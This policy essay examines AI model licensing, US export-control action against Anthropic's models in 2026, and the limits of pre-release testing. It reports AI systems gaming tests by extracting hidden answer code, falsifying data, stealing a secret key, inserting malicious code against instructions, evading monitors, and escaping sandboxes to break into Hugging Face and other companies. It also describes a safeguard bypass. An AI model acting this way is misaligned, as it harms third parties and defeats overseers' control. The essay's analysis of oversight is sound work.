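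The process can be fairly quick. Companies in Beijing had filed 216 models by February, and officials there said they had cut the average time to two months by guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Registering applications separately is also a practical way to decide what counts as a new product, since a company that builds on an existing model doesn't have to repeat the whole review.

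But the Chinese system mainly checks the content of a service's answers. The 2023 rules require services to uphold "core socialist values", and providers test them with a large set of questions designed to reveal forbidden answers. Examiners can read those answers and order changes if they later find a mistake. Judging whether a model could help cause an epidemic takes more expertise, and a mistake could be impossible to correct. China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services a year, but not that it can recognise the most dangerous ones.

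China's system also gives some support to Castro's comparison with censorship, because the officials who control access to the market also decide which political answers are acceptable. An American law could guard against this by limiting the agency to a few physical dangers and letting courts enforce that limit. The Chinese rules also leave a gap for irreversible harms, because they apply to services offered to the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing it.

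## How the United States blocked and delayed models in 2026

In June 2026, the US federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third, although the country has no filing system like China's and no law that requires approval. Officials acted without a published test or a statute written for AI.

### The order of 2 June

In May, Kevin Hassett spoke of AI systems being "proven safe", as drugs are, which suggested that compulsory vetting was coming. The White House was drafting a milder order, which would have asked developers to submit models voluntarily up to 90 days before release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives objected that this would slow them down. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects".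 He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, cut the 90 days to 30. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide, using classified tests, whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order deals only with cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

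Section 3 of the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, but Section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws. The order therefore gave officials no new power to block a model, but they could still use existing ones, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according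 to Gizmodo. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

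The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Sacks called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said the government had offered only verbal evidence (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

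An unnamed official gave Axios a further reason for the controls, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats this account. The June order had given agencies until 2 July to begin improving their defences, and the controls ended two days earlier. The dates fit the official's account, but no published document links the deadline to the end of the controls.

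On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos, according to Tech Policy Press. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days. The first American organisations to regain access to Mythos had been without it for 14 days, and others waited longer.

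### The GPT-5.6 review

An unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Anthropic directive (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The source said two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described this as the government's first such request to an American company before a launch.

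OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and added that this shouldn't become the "long-term default". Quartz (2026) reported that access went first to 20 partners. OpenAI supplied names and the government responded to them.

CAISI, the federal testing office, then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had received a "green light". An unnamed White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

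The official was right about the law, since nobody has pointed to a legal order addressed to OpenAI. But the company had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) asks how voluntary a review can be when export controls may follow a refusal. OpenAI might have cooperated without that threat, because its talks with officials began earlier. The government also may not have been responsible for all 13 days, since Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch.

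### A framework that nobody outside can read

Companies agreed at the White House on 4 August to the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, according to Fortune (2026). The administration declined to publish it. The test threshold was classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but an official told Axios that this didn't oblige the White House to broadcast it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

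The public knows about its contents only through unnamed people who attended briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state of the art". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. That is a serious gap for irreversible harms, because no later order can recall an open model.

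The White House accord in September added company controls and outside audits, and on 3 December the administration and the signatories set dates for them. According to CNA, the companies promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. These commitments give officials no power to stop a release, and they don't restrict the power Commerce used in June.

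### Whether using a model is an export

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company immediately by sending an "is informed" letter, and it has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

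The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions. One permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a worldwide ban on these grounds has no precedent.

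A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's computers. Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests many legislators thought the existing law didn't cover it.

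The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on an American model's answers, a process called distillation, so repeated access does transfer technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the comparison with software does not support this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version as an export. Rozenshtein considered the directive's legal basis at least plausible, because answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. But that would be a stronger reason to block those answers than to block every use of the model.

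### Thresholds and appeals

In June, the government hadn't finished setting a threshold for dangerous models, even a secret one, so Anthropic couldn't have known in advance that the Amazon finding would be enough to stop Fable. Under the later framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that they may not be able to tell on their own. The public cannot comment on the criteria.

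A published threshold is possible in principle. After the shutdown, Anthropic proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same work. The administration might have scored it differently, but both sides would at least have been using the same criteria.

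Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what evidence Commerce had used, whether it had let Anthropic fix the problem first, and who could restore access. They also asked, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the export statute's interagency and public notice process, and they requested answers by 26 June.

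Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, much sooner than an ordinary lawsuit could have reached judgment. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. When it regained its models, it promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. It presented these promises as a continuation of earlier cooperation, and neither side published any terms. HSF Kramer advises other companies that negotiating may work faster than going to court. That is probably sound advice for a company losing customers, but a private settlement gives the next developer no rule to rely on.

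### What fast action achieved

The directive shows that the government can stop a model within hours, and all three delays were shorter than the 30 days the June order allows for a voluntary review. This should reassure people who worry that an agency would be too slow. If the Amazon method had exposed a serious danger, a regulator that needed months to hold hearings would have acted too late.

Anthropic could switch the models off quickly because users reached them through its own and its partners' services. But the government acted after three days of public use, which would be late for a model that could help start an epidemic. It had a chance to object earlier, since Anthropic had worked with American officials and others to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, objects that the government disabled a model within 24 hours of a complaint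 from one company, even though it had already reviewed that model.

Nobody knows what harm any of the delays prevented. Suppose leaving Fable available would have carried a 1% chance of a major cyberattack during those 19 days. There would have been a 99% chance of no attack even without the directive, so the absence of an attack is almost no evidence that the directive worked. It isn't evidence that the directive was pointless either, because preventing a 1% chance of a very large disaster could justify a few weeks' delay. Officials may also have known things they couldn't publish. Mayer Brown, which doubts parts of the legal theory, thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for fearing foreign military use.

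The clearest lasting result is a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more of the harmless requests made during routine programming. If older models can do what the Amazon researchers did, the filter takes little away from attackers. The shutdown also took Mythos away from organisations that were using it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of government oversight, calls the shutdown reckless for that reason. The delay may have made cyberattacks more likely, although nobody has measured this.

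### The quarrel with Anthropic

The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months before the directive. Anthropic had tried to limit how the military could use its models, and the government responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was challenging that designation in court. After the shutdown, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each day proved the Pentagon was right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans at the time to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

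The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against the suspicion that only Anthropic would face restrictions. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took it as answering whether Anthropic had been singled out. But OpenAI received a request and launched its model in stages, while Anthropic received an order and had 90 minutes to comply. The difference may have been because OpenAI hadn't yet released its model and was cooperating, whereas Anthropic, by Sacks's account, had refused to act. It may also have been because officials disliked Anthropic. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't judge the two models by a common standard to see which explanation is better.

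That is the main objection to unlimited discretion, and it applies even if every official acted honestly. A developer that sees a rival punished after a political dispute has reason to avoid disputes of its own, including over how the government uses AI. Lutnick's explanation for restoring Fable was too vague to reassure such a developer. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

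Officials who choose a model's first customers can also do favours for other businesses. An approved bank or software company could have used GPT-5.6 for nearly two weeks before its competitors. The August framework still lets officials help choose early users, and the list of trusted partners is secret.

Dean Ball, the leading advocate of opt-in certification, called the directive "baffling", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He pointed out that the administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China, yet had cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

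### A law or no power at all

People who wanted stronger oversight mostly concluded that Congress should write a law. Anthropic complied but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Transformer called the June directive the worst version of a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress consider whether to require testing before release and warned that a voluntary system leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

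A statute could require a published standard, detailed written reasons and a deadline for the government's decision. In June, Commerce had published no standard and gave no details of the danger in its letter to Anthropic. But a statute could not settle whether the Amazon finding was dangerous, which would still depend on tests that both sides trusted. The government could also follow clear procedures and still make the wrong decision. Congress would also have to limit the export power, or officials could bypass the new procedure by sending another letter.

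The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes government approval, argued instead that because all software has vulnerabilities, finding a new one shouldn't let the government shut down a laboratory's models. On this view, the government abused its power, and Congress should remove that power rather than make the abuse routine through a licensing law.

Their position is stronger than Sexton allows. He wants a law partly because officials already have power over releases, but in Anthropic's case that power rested on an untested reading of export law. If the courts rejected that reading and Congress declined to extend export controls to remote access, officials could no longer shut down a model this way. Americans could then choose between a limited approval power and none, and the June episode would be a poor reason for choosing none when a model threatened irreversible harm.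 If the reading survives, then without a new law officials will keep the power they used on Anthropic and have no published standard for using it again.

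## What tests before release can show, and who can run them

A licensing agency, a private certifier and an annual auditor would all have to rely on much the same tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September model, includes results from OpenAI's own staff, a British government institute and several private evaluators. These groups mostly gave the model tasks and counted how often it did something dangerous. Giving the decision to a different body wouldn't make those counts more informative. The earlier examples assumed that a test catches 80% of dangerous models. Nobody knows the real figure for a frontier test, because measuring it would require many models already known to be dangerous.

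### Showing that a model can, and that it can't

An examiner can prove that a model can do something dangerous by watching it succeed once. A model's failure proves much less, since a better prompt, more time or different tools might have led to success. In 2025, the federal testing office, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. Its testers first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. After more work, they combined them with another technique and could take control of the agent's session about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

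Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. On 1 December 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had obtained an administrator's credentials in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

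Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the result's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test therefore doesn't show that Astra could break into a well-guarded company. Where Sol failed, it might have succeeded with better tools or a skilled person guiding it.

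OpenAI faced this problem in August, when it couldn't rule out that the first Astra model had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but no ideas about where to look. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It also broke through the defences of an operating system within 12 hours.

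Irregular, a private security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The successes at OpenAI still count, but these failures suggest that Astra's abilities varied a good deal between targets, which matters when deciding what "many" systems means.

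Biology is harder to test because no responsible examiner would let a model help make a dangerous pathogen to find out whether it could. OpenAI checked for Critical biological ability with four substitute tasks, including predicting how changes to a human protein would affect its function. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four, scoring 0.40 on the protein task, for example, where the threshold was 0.60. But OpenAI set the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that the thresholds were difficult to choose. Falling short of them is some evidence that Astra can't design a new pathogen, but a working attack is much stronger evidence that it can hack.

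A low score can also mean that a model refused to answer. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. It would have scored 90% if its refusals had counted as correct answers. Partly because of results like this, OpenAI treats Astra as able to give beginners meaningful help with known biological threats.

A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 came closer to measuring real help. In it, 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to making viruses, some with access to the AI models of the time and the others with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. Only nine people completed it in all, so the result is consistent with AI either doubling the success rate or halving it. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't make the work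 easy for beginners, but it provides little evidence about the more capable models of late 2026.

### Three scores for the same model

METR, a non-profit evaluator, tries to measure the length of task a model can handle. It gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) explained that its estimate depended on how it counted those attempts.

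| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

If a law required special approval for models that could handle 50-hour tasks, Sol would not need approval under METR's usual rule but would under either alternative. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure honest programming. But a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some skill at hacking, so counting that as failure could hide a danger. A law would have to specify the scoring method as well as the threshold, and developers would probably argue about both.

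METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other test scores suggested that Sol wasn't far more capable than existing models. That judgement was sensible, but the other scores came from OpenAI, so METR's outside assessment relied partly on the developer's evidence.

### How many trials it takes to find a rare failure

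Once a model is clearly able to do something dangerous, an examiner has to test whether its safeguards will hold. This requires showing that failures are rare, which takes many trials.

If a model's true failure rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. An examiner who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Over 10 million similar uses, a 1% rate would mean about 100,000 failures. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the examiner would need about 3 million such trials to bring the limit down to one in a million.

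Apollo Research, another private evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. An examiner who ran the task only 300 times would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification.

Most uses of a model could not cause a catastrophe, so the number of serious attempts matters more than the total number of uses. But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also search for the questions that work best. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's testers use software that sends a model thousands of prompts, and that they got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

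Developers can reply that one bad answer isn't enough to cause an epidemic. OpenAI expects that someone making a pathogen would need repeated, tailored help, which would give the company time to notice and ban the user. This is a good argument when the model runs on the developer's computers, unless an attacker spreads the questions over many accounts without being noticed. It doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

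Drug trials have the same statistical limit. If none of 300 patients has a fatal reaction, the risk of one could still be up to 1%. But regulators can withdraw a drug when the first deaths appear.

### Whether the trials resemble real use

The 3/n rule holds only if trials are independent and resemble the uses that matter. Test sets often meet neither condition. If an examiner runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model always responds to a scenario in the same way, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10% instead of 1%. Users and attackers will also think of scenarios that the examiners did not.

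AISI's pre-release tests of Astra show how much the choice of scenario matters. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. In some runs, Astra invented fake identities and inserted malicious code into open-source software that had nothing to do with the exercise. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and no real systems were at risk.

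How often Astra misbehaved depended heavily on its instructions. In AISI results that OpenAI published earlier in September, it misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more clearly. Neither figure is Astra's general failure rate, because real users will write both careful and careless instructions.

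Astra looked much more dangerous than Sol in AISI's test, but OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target outside the assignment. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Both results may be correct for their own scenarios. Repeating OpenAI's test wouldn't have revealed the problem that AISI found, which supports the earlier suggestion that a second team should design some of its own tests.

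Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of its coding tool and had Astra produce a new final response to each, while another model imitated the software tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 responses as seriously misaligned, or about 630 per million. In one of them, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without permission. The monitor found no sign of a broader harmful plan in any response. Even if it missed nothing and the tasks were independent, the true rate of such plans could still be as high as about 55 per million.

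This method is better than relying only on invented scenarios, and OpenAI used it to find that Astra had less than half as many serious flags as Sol. But OpenAI's employees aren't trying to start epidemics, so their past tasks can't show how the model would respond to someone who is. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at evading its monitors when told to, so a clean report from a monitor is less reassuring.

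### Budgets and staff

Showing that failures are rare can be expensive. A typical run of AISI's network test with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Bringing the limit on the failure rate down to 0.01% would take 30,000 runs and cost about $5 million, a third of CAISI's $15 million annual budget. Three million runs would cost about $500 million. Asking a model simple questions costs far less, but it reveals less about what the model will do over many hours of work.

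Building the tests is also expensive. AISI spent five months building the network with help from a private security company, and the fastest run solved it in little more than five hours. Examiners therefore have to keep building harder tests. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, and notes that observers with very different politics agree CAISI has too few staff. A larger budget would pay for more trials and better tests, but a one-in-a-million failure would still be hard to find with the most realistic tests.

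In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's federal blueprint, Khan (2026) argues that the American government lacks the developers' talent and latest testing methods but could acquire them. AISI's record supports her. Its staff found misbehaviour that OpenAI's own test had missed, and the 25-year-old who leads its red team came from the United States. But CAISI may not be able to recruit as well on its present budget. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI didn't finish testing in time, so a shortage of staff would weaken the requirement.

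### Access to models

Public and private examiners have both obtained unusually deep access, because developers agreed to give it.

| Examiner | Access in a recent test | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, public | Early access to ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI took part voluntarily |
| UK AISI, public | Astra before release, with its hacking filters off | Too little time to finish some tests |
| METR, private | GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning visible, and a version without its usual restrictions | OpenAI had to approve the report |
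| Apollo Research, private | A near-final version of Astra | Three days in all |

The public examiners didn't have a clear advantage over the private ones. METR could read Sol's reasoning, and OpenAI told it about misbehaviour inside the company. AISI, a government body, couldn't complete its tests of whether monitors would catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* thanks OpenAI for the depth of testing it allowed. The thanks may be deserved, but an examiner that relies on a developer's goodwill for access has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

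A government could change this by giving examiners a legal right to access the model and its internal reasoning, with enough time to test it. The law could give licensed private examiners the same right. The need for access is therefore a strong reason to make testing compulsory, but not a strong reason to have public employees do it.

### Classified knowledge and independence

Governments have better information about threats than private examiners do. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to make biological weapons and which steps they find difficult, so their advice could help examiners test whether a model assists with those steps. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of AISI's simulated network. Sexton expects private examiners to find classified information more cumbersome to use.

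The American government can't yet make full use of this advantage. Khan points out that agencies don't have usable clearances and arrangements for sharing data with each other. A private examiner with cleared staff might even learn more than a public one if other agencies wouldn't share what they knew with the public examiner. Still, a public office needs fewer new permissions to combine secret intelligence with a model's test results. For biological and military threats, this is the most convincing reason to involve one.

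An examiner's independence depends partly on who chooses and pays it, and also on its contract. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight".

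METR deserves credit for that candour, and developers have good reasons to keep technical secrets. A law could protect those secrets while forbidding developers to suppress an examiner's conclusions. The examiner could send a full report to the government and publish a shorter one.

Public examiners face other pressures. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which shut down Anthropic's models in June without a published standard. A developer may hesitate to tell CAISI about a problem if doing so could lead to another sudden order. The administration could also press CAISI to go easy on a company it liked. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its testing methods with the companies it tested, giving them influence over a public examiner they don't pay. Public ownership also doesn't make testing safe. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking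 during testing* (2026) reported that models in AISI's tests took actions against real people and organisations in July.

Neither government nor private examiners have an accepted way to measure the risk that people will lose control of an AI system. A law that required a pass mark for this today would imply more precision than the tests can support. Examiners can do better by reporting how many trials they ran, under what conditions, and how high the failure rate could still be given the results. Someone must then decide on the public's behalf whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which takes more than technical skill.

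## Harms that arise before release or beyond a national regulator's reach

Approval before release takes effect when a developer wants to offer a model to the public. In 2026, models from four American developers broke into other organisations' computers while the developers or their contractors were still testing them. The known damage was mostly repairable, but a model capable of irreversible harm would have had the same opportunity.

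### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to one of them, which was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents in these training runs were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. By 26 May, one had reached the internet, and on 26 June agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service. That same day, OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that the government had requested. Federal testers were therefore focusing on a model about to be released, while the more serious trouble involved models that no law required anyone outside OpenAI to examine.

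OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage in early July and resumed testing its models' hacking abilities. From 11 July, agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security alarms went off only on 19 July, the day agents gained full control of one of its research clusters. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the internet without permission, but the people handling the July outage did not realise how significant this was.

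Approval before release would not have applied to the main model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, just after its public release, but approving Sol would not have prevented the incident. OpenAI later found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. An agency could therefore correctly find the public version safe and still learn little about how the model would behave inside the company.

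Certifying the developer could have covered this case, since Ball's certifiers would examine research practices as well as products. An auditor who visited once a year would probably not have been there during the six weeks between the first unauthorised internet access and the attack. But the auditor could have found out beforehand that OpenAI monitored much of its training and internal coding but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight.

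### One evaluator's mistake

The other break-ins happened because Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra, ran some of its hacking exercises with an internet connection by mistake.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found break-ins by its models at three organisations, the earliest in April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Opus 4.7 gained access to several hundred rows of one company's data and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Two of the organisations did not notice the break-ins until Anthropic told them. In a later, wider review, Anthropic counted four incidents, all in tests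 built by the same partner.

Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the hack to a configuration error. Irregular had run that test too, according to Fortune (2026). The Record reports that OpenAI also acknowledged a case in an Irregular test, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google announced nothing until The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google thought disclosure unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it detected the mistake.

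| Models | Would approval before release have applied? | Would certification of the developer have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | No, because OpenAI never meant to release it | Yes, if the standard covered internal tests |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Yes, but only after the tests that caused the harm | Yes, if the standard covered outside evaluators |
| Anthropic's research model | No, because it was for internal use | Yes, on the same condition |
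| Meta's and Google's models | Not to the tests themselves | Yes, on the same condition |

Certification helps only if the standard covers the right activities. Anthropic already held its ISO certificate, but it concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work before July had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

An approval law could make such accidents more common by requiring more testing. Anthropic's first review found one incident for every 47,000 runs. Bringing the upper limit on a model's failure rate down to 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs, as calculated earlier, which at Anthropic's rate would cause about 0.6 incidents per model. This isn't a forecast, because Irregular has fixed the fault behind all of Anthropic's cases. Still, a law that requires dangerous tests should also require examiners, including public ones, to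 contain them. In a test by Britain's AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, to which AISI had deliberately given it access.

### How much of the danger is internal

In June 2026, before any of these incidents became public, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that most of the risk lies in internal deployment.

The objection is strongest for loss of control. A developer may use a model internally to write code for its successor or watch for security breaches, often with fewer safeguards than in the version customers use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if such a model worked against its developer's intentions, the fault could spread to the developer's other models and systems. This could happen without any customer using the model.

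The objection is weaker for biological weapons, because most potential attackers are outside the company and can't use a model until the developer releases it or somebody steals it. Whether internal deployment accounts for most of the risk therefore depends on how likely loss of control is compared with misuse, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

A check at release can be worthwhile even if Greenblatt is right. In the earlier invented example, testing prevented 16 in expected harm and sacrificed 14.2 in benefits. If more than about 11% of the danger arose before release, the lost benefits would exceed the harm prevented. But if a dangerous model caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, testing at release would be worthwhile unless more than about 91% of the danger arose earlier. For the worst harms, Greenblatt's objection is therefore a reason to add earlier checks while keeping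 the one at release.

### Overseeing the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers rather than particular models. Their sample rule covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. They argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Many small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model.

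A law could instead apply only to models with dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. Some dangers have little to do with any one model, such as a spy stealing a research secret or an employee sabotaging safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in company procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

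The Hugging Face attack supports their argument. A rule based on size might well have covered OpenAI's research model, which was comparable to Sol. But testing the finished model would not have fixed the lack of monitoring or ensured that the May warning reached the right people. An inspector responsible for the whole company could have looked for both problems.

But regulating the company doesn't settle what the inspector may do. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave that open, and their approach would allow anything from an annual report to a power to halt training. Inspectors who only examined procedures could miss a particular model's ability to help with a pathogen, so a law would still need to require tests of individual models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept.

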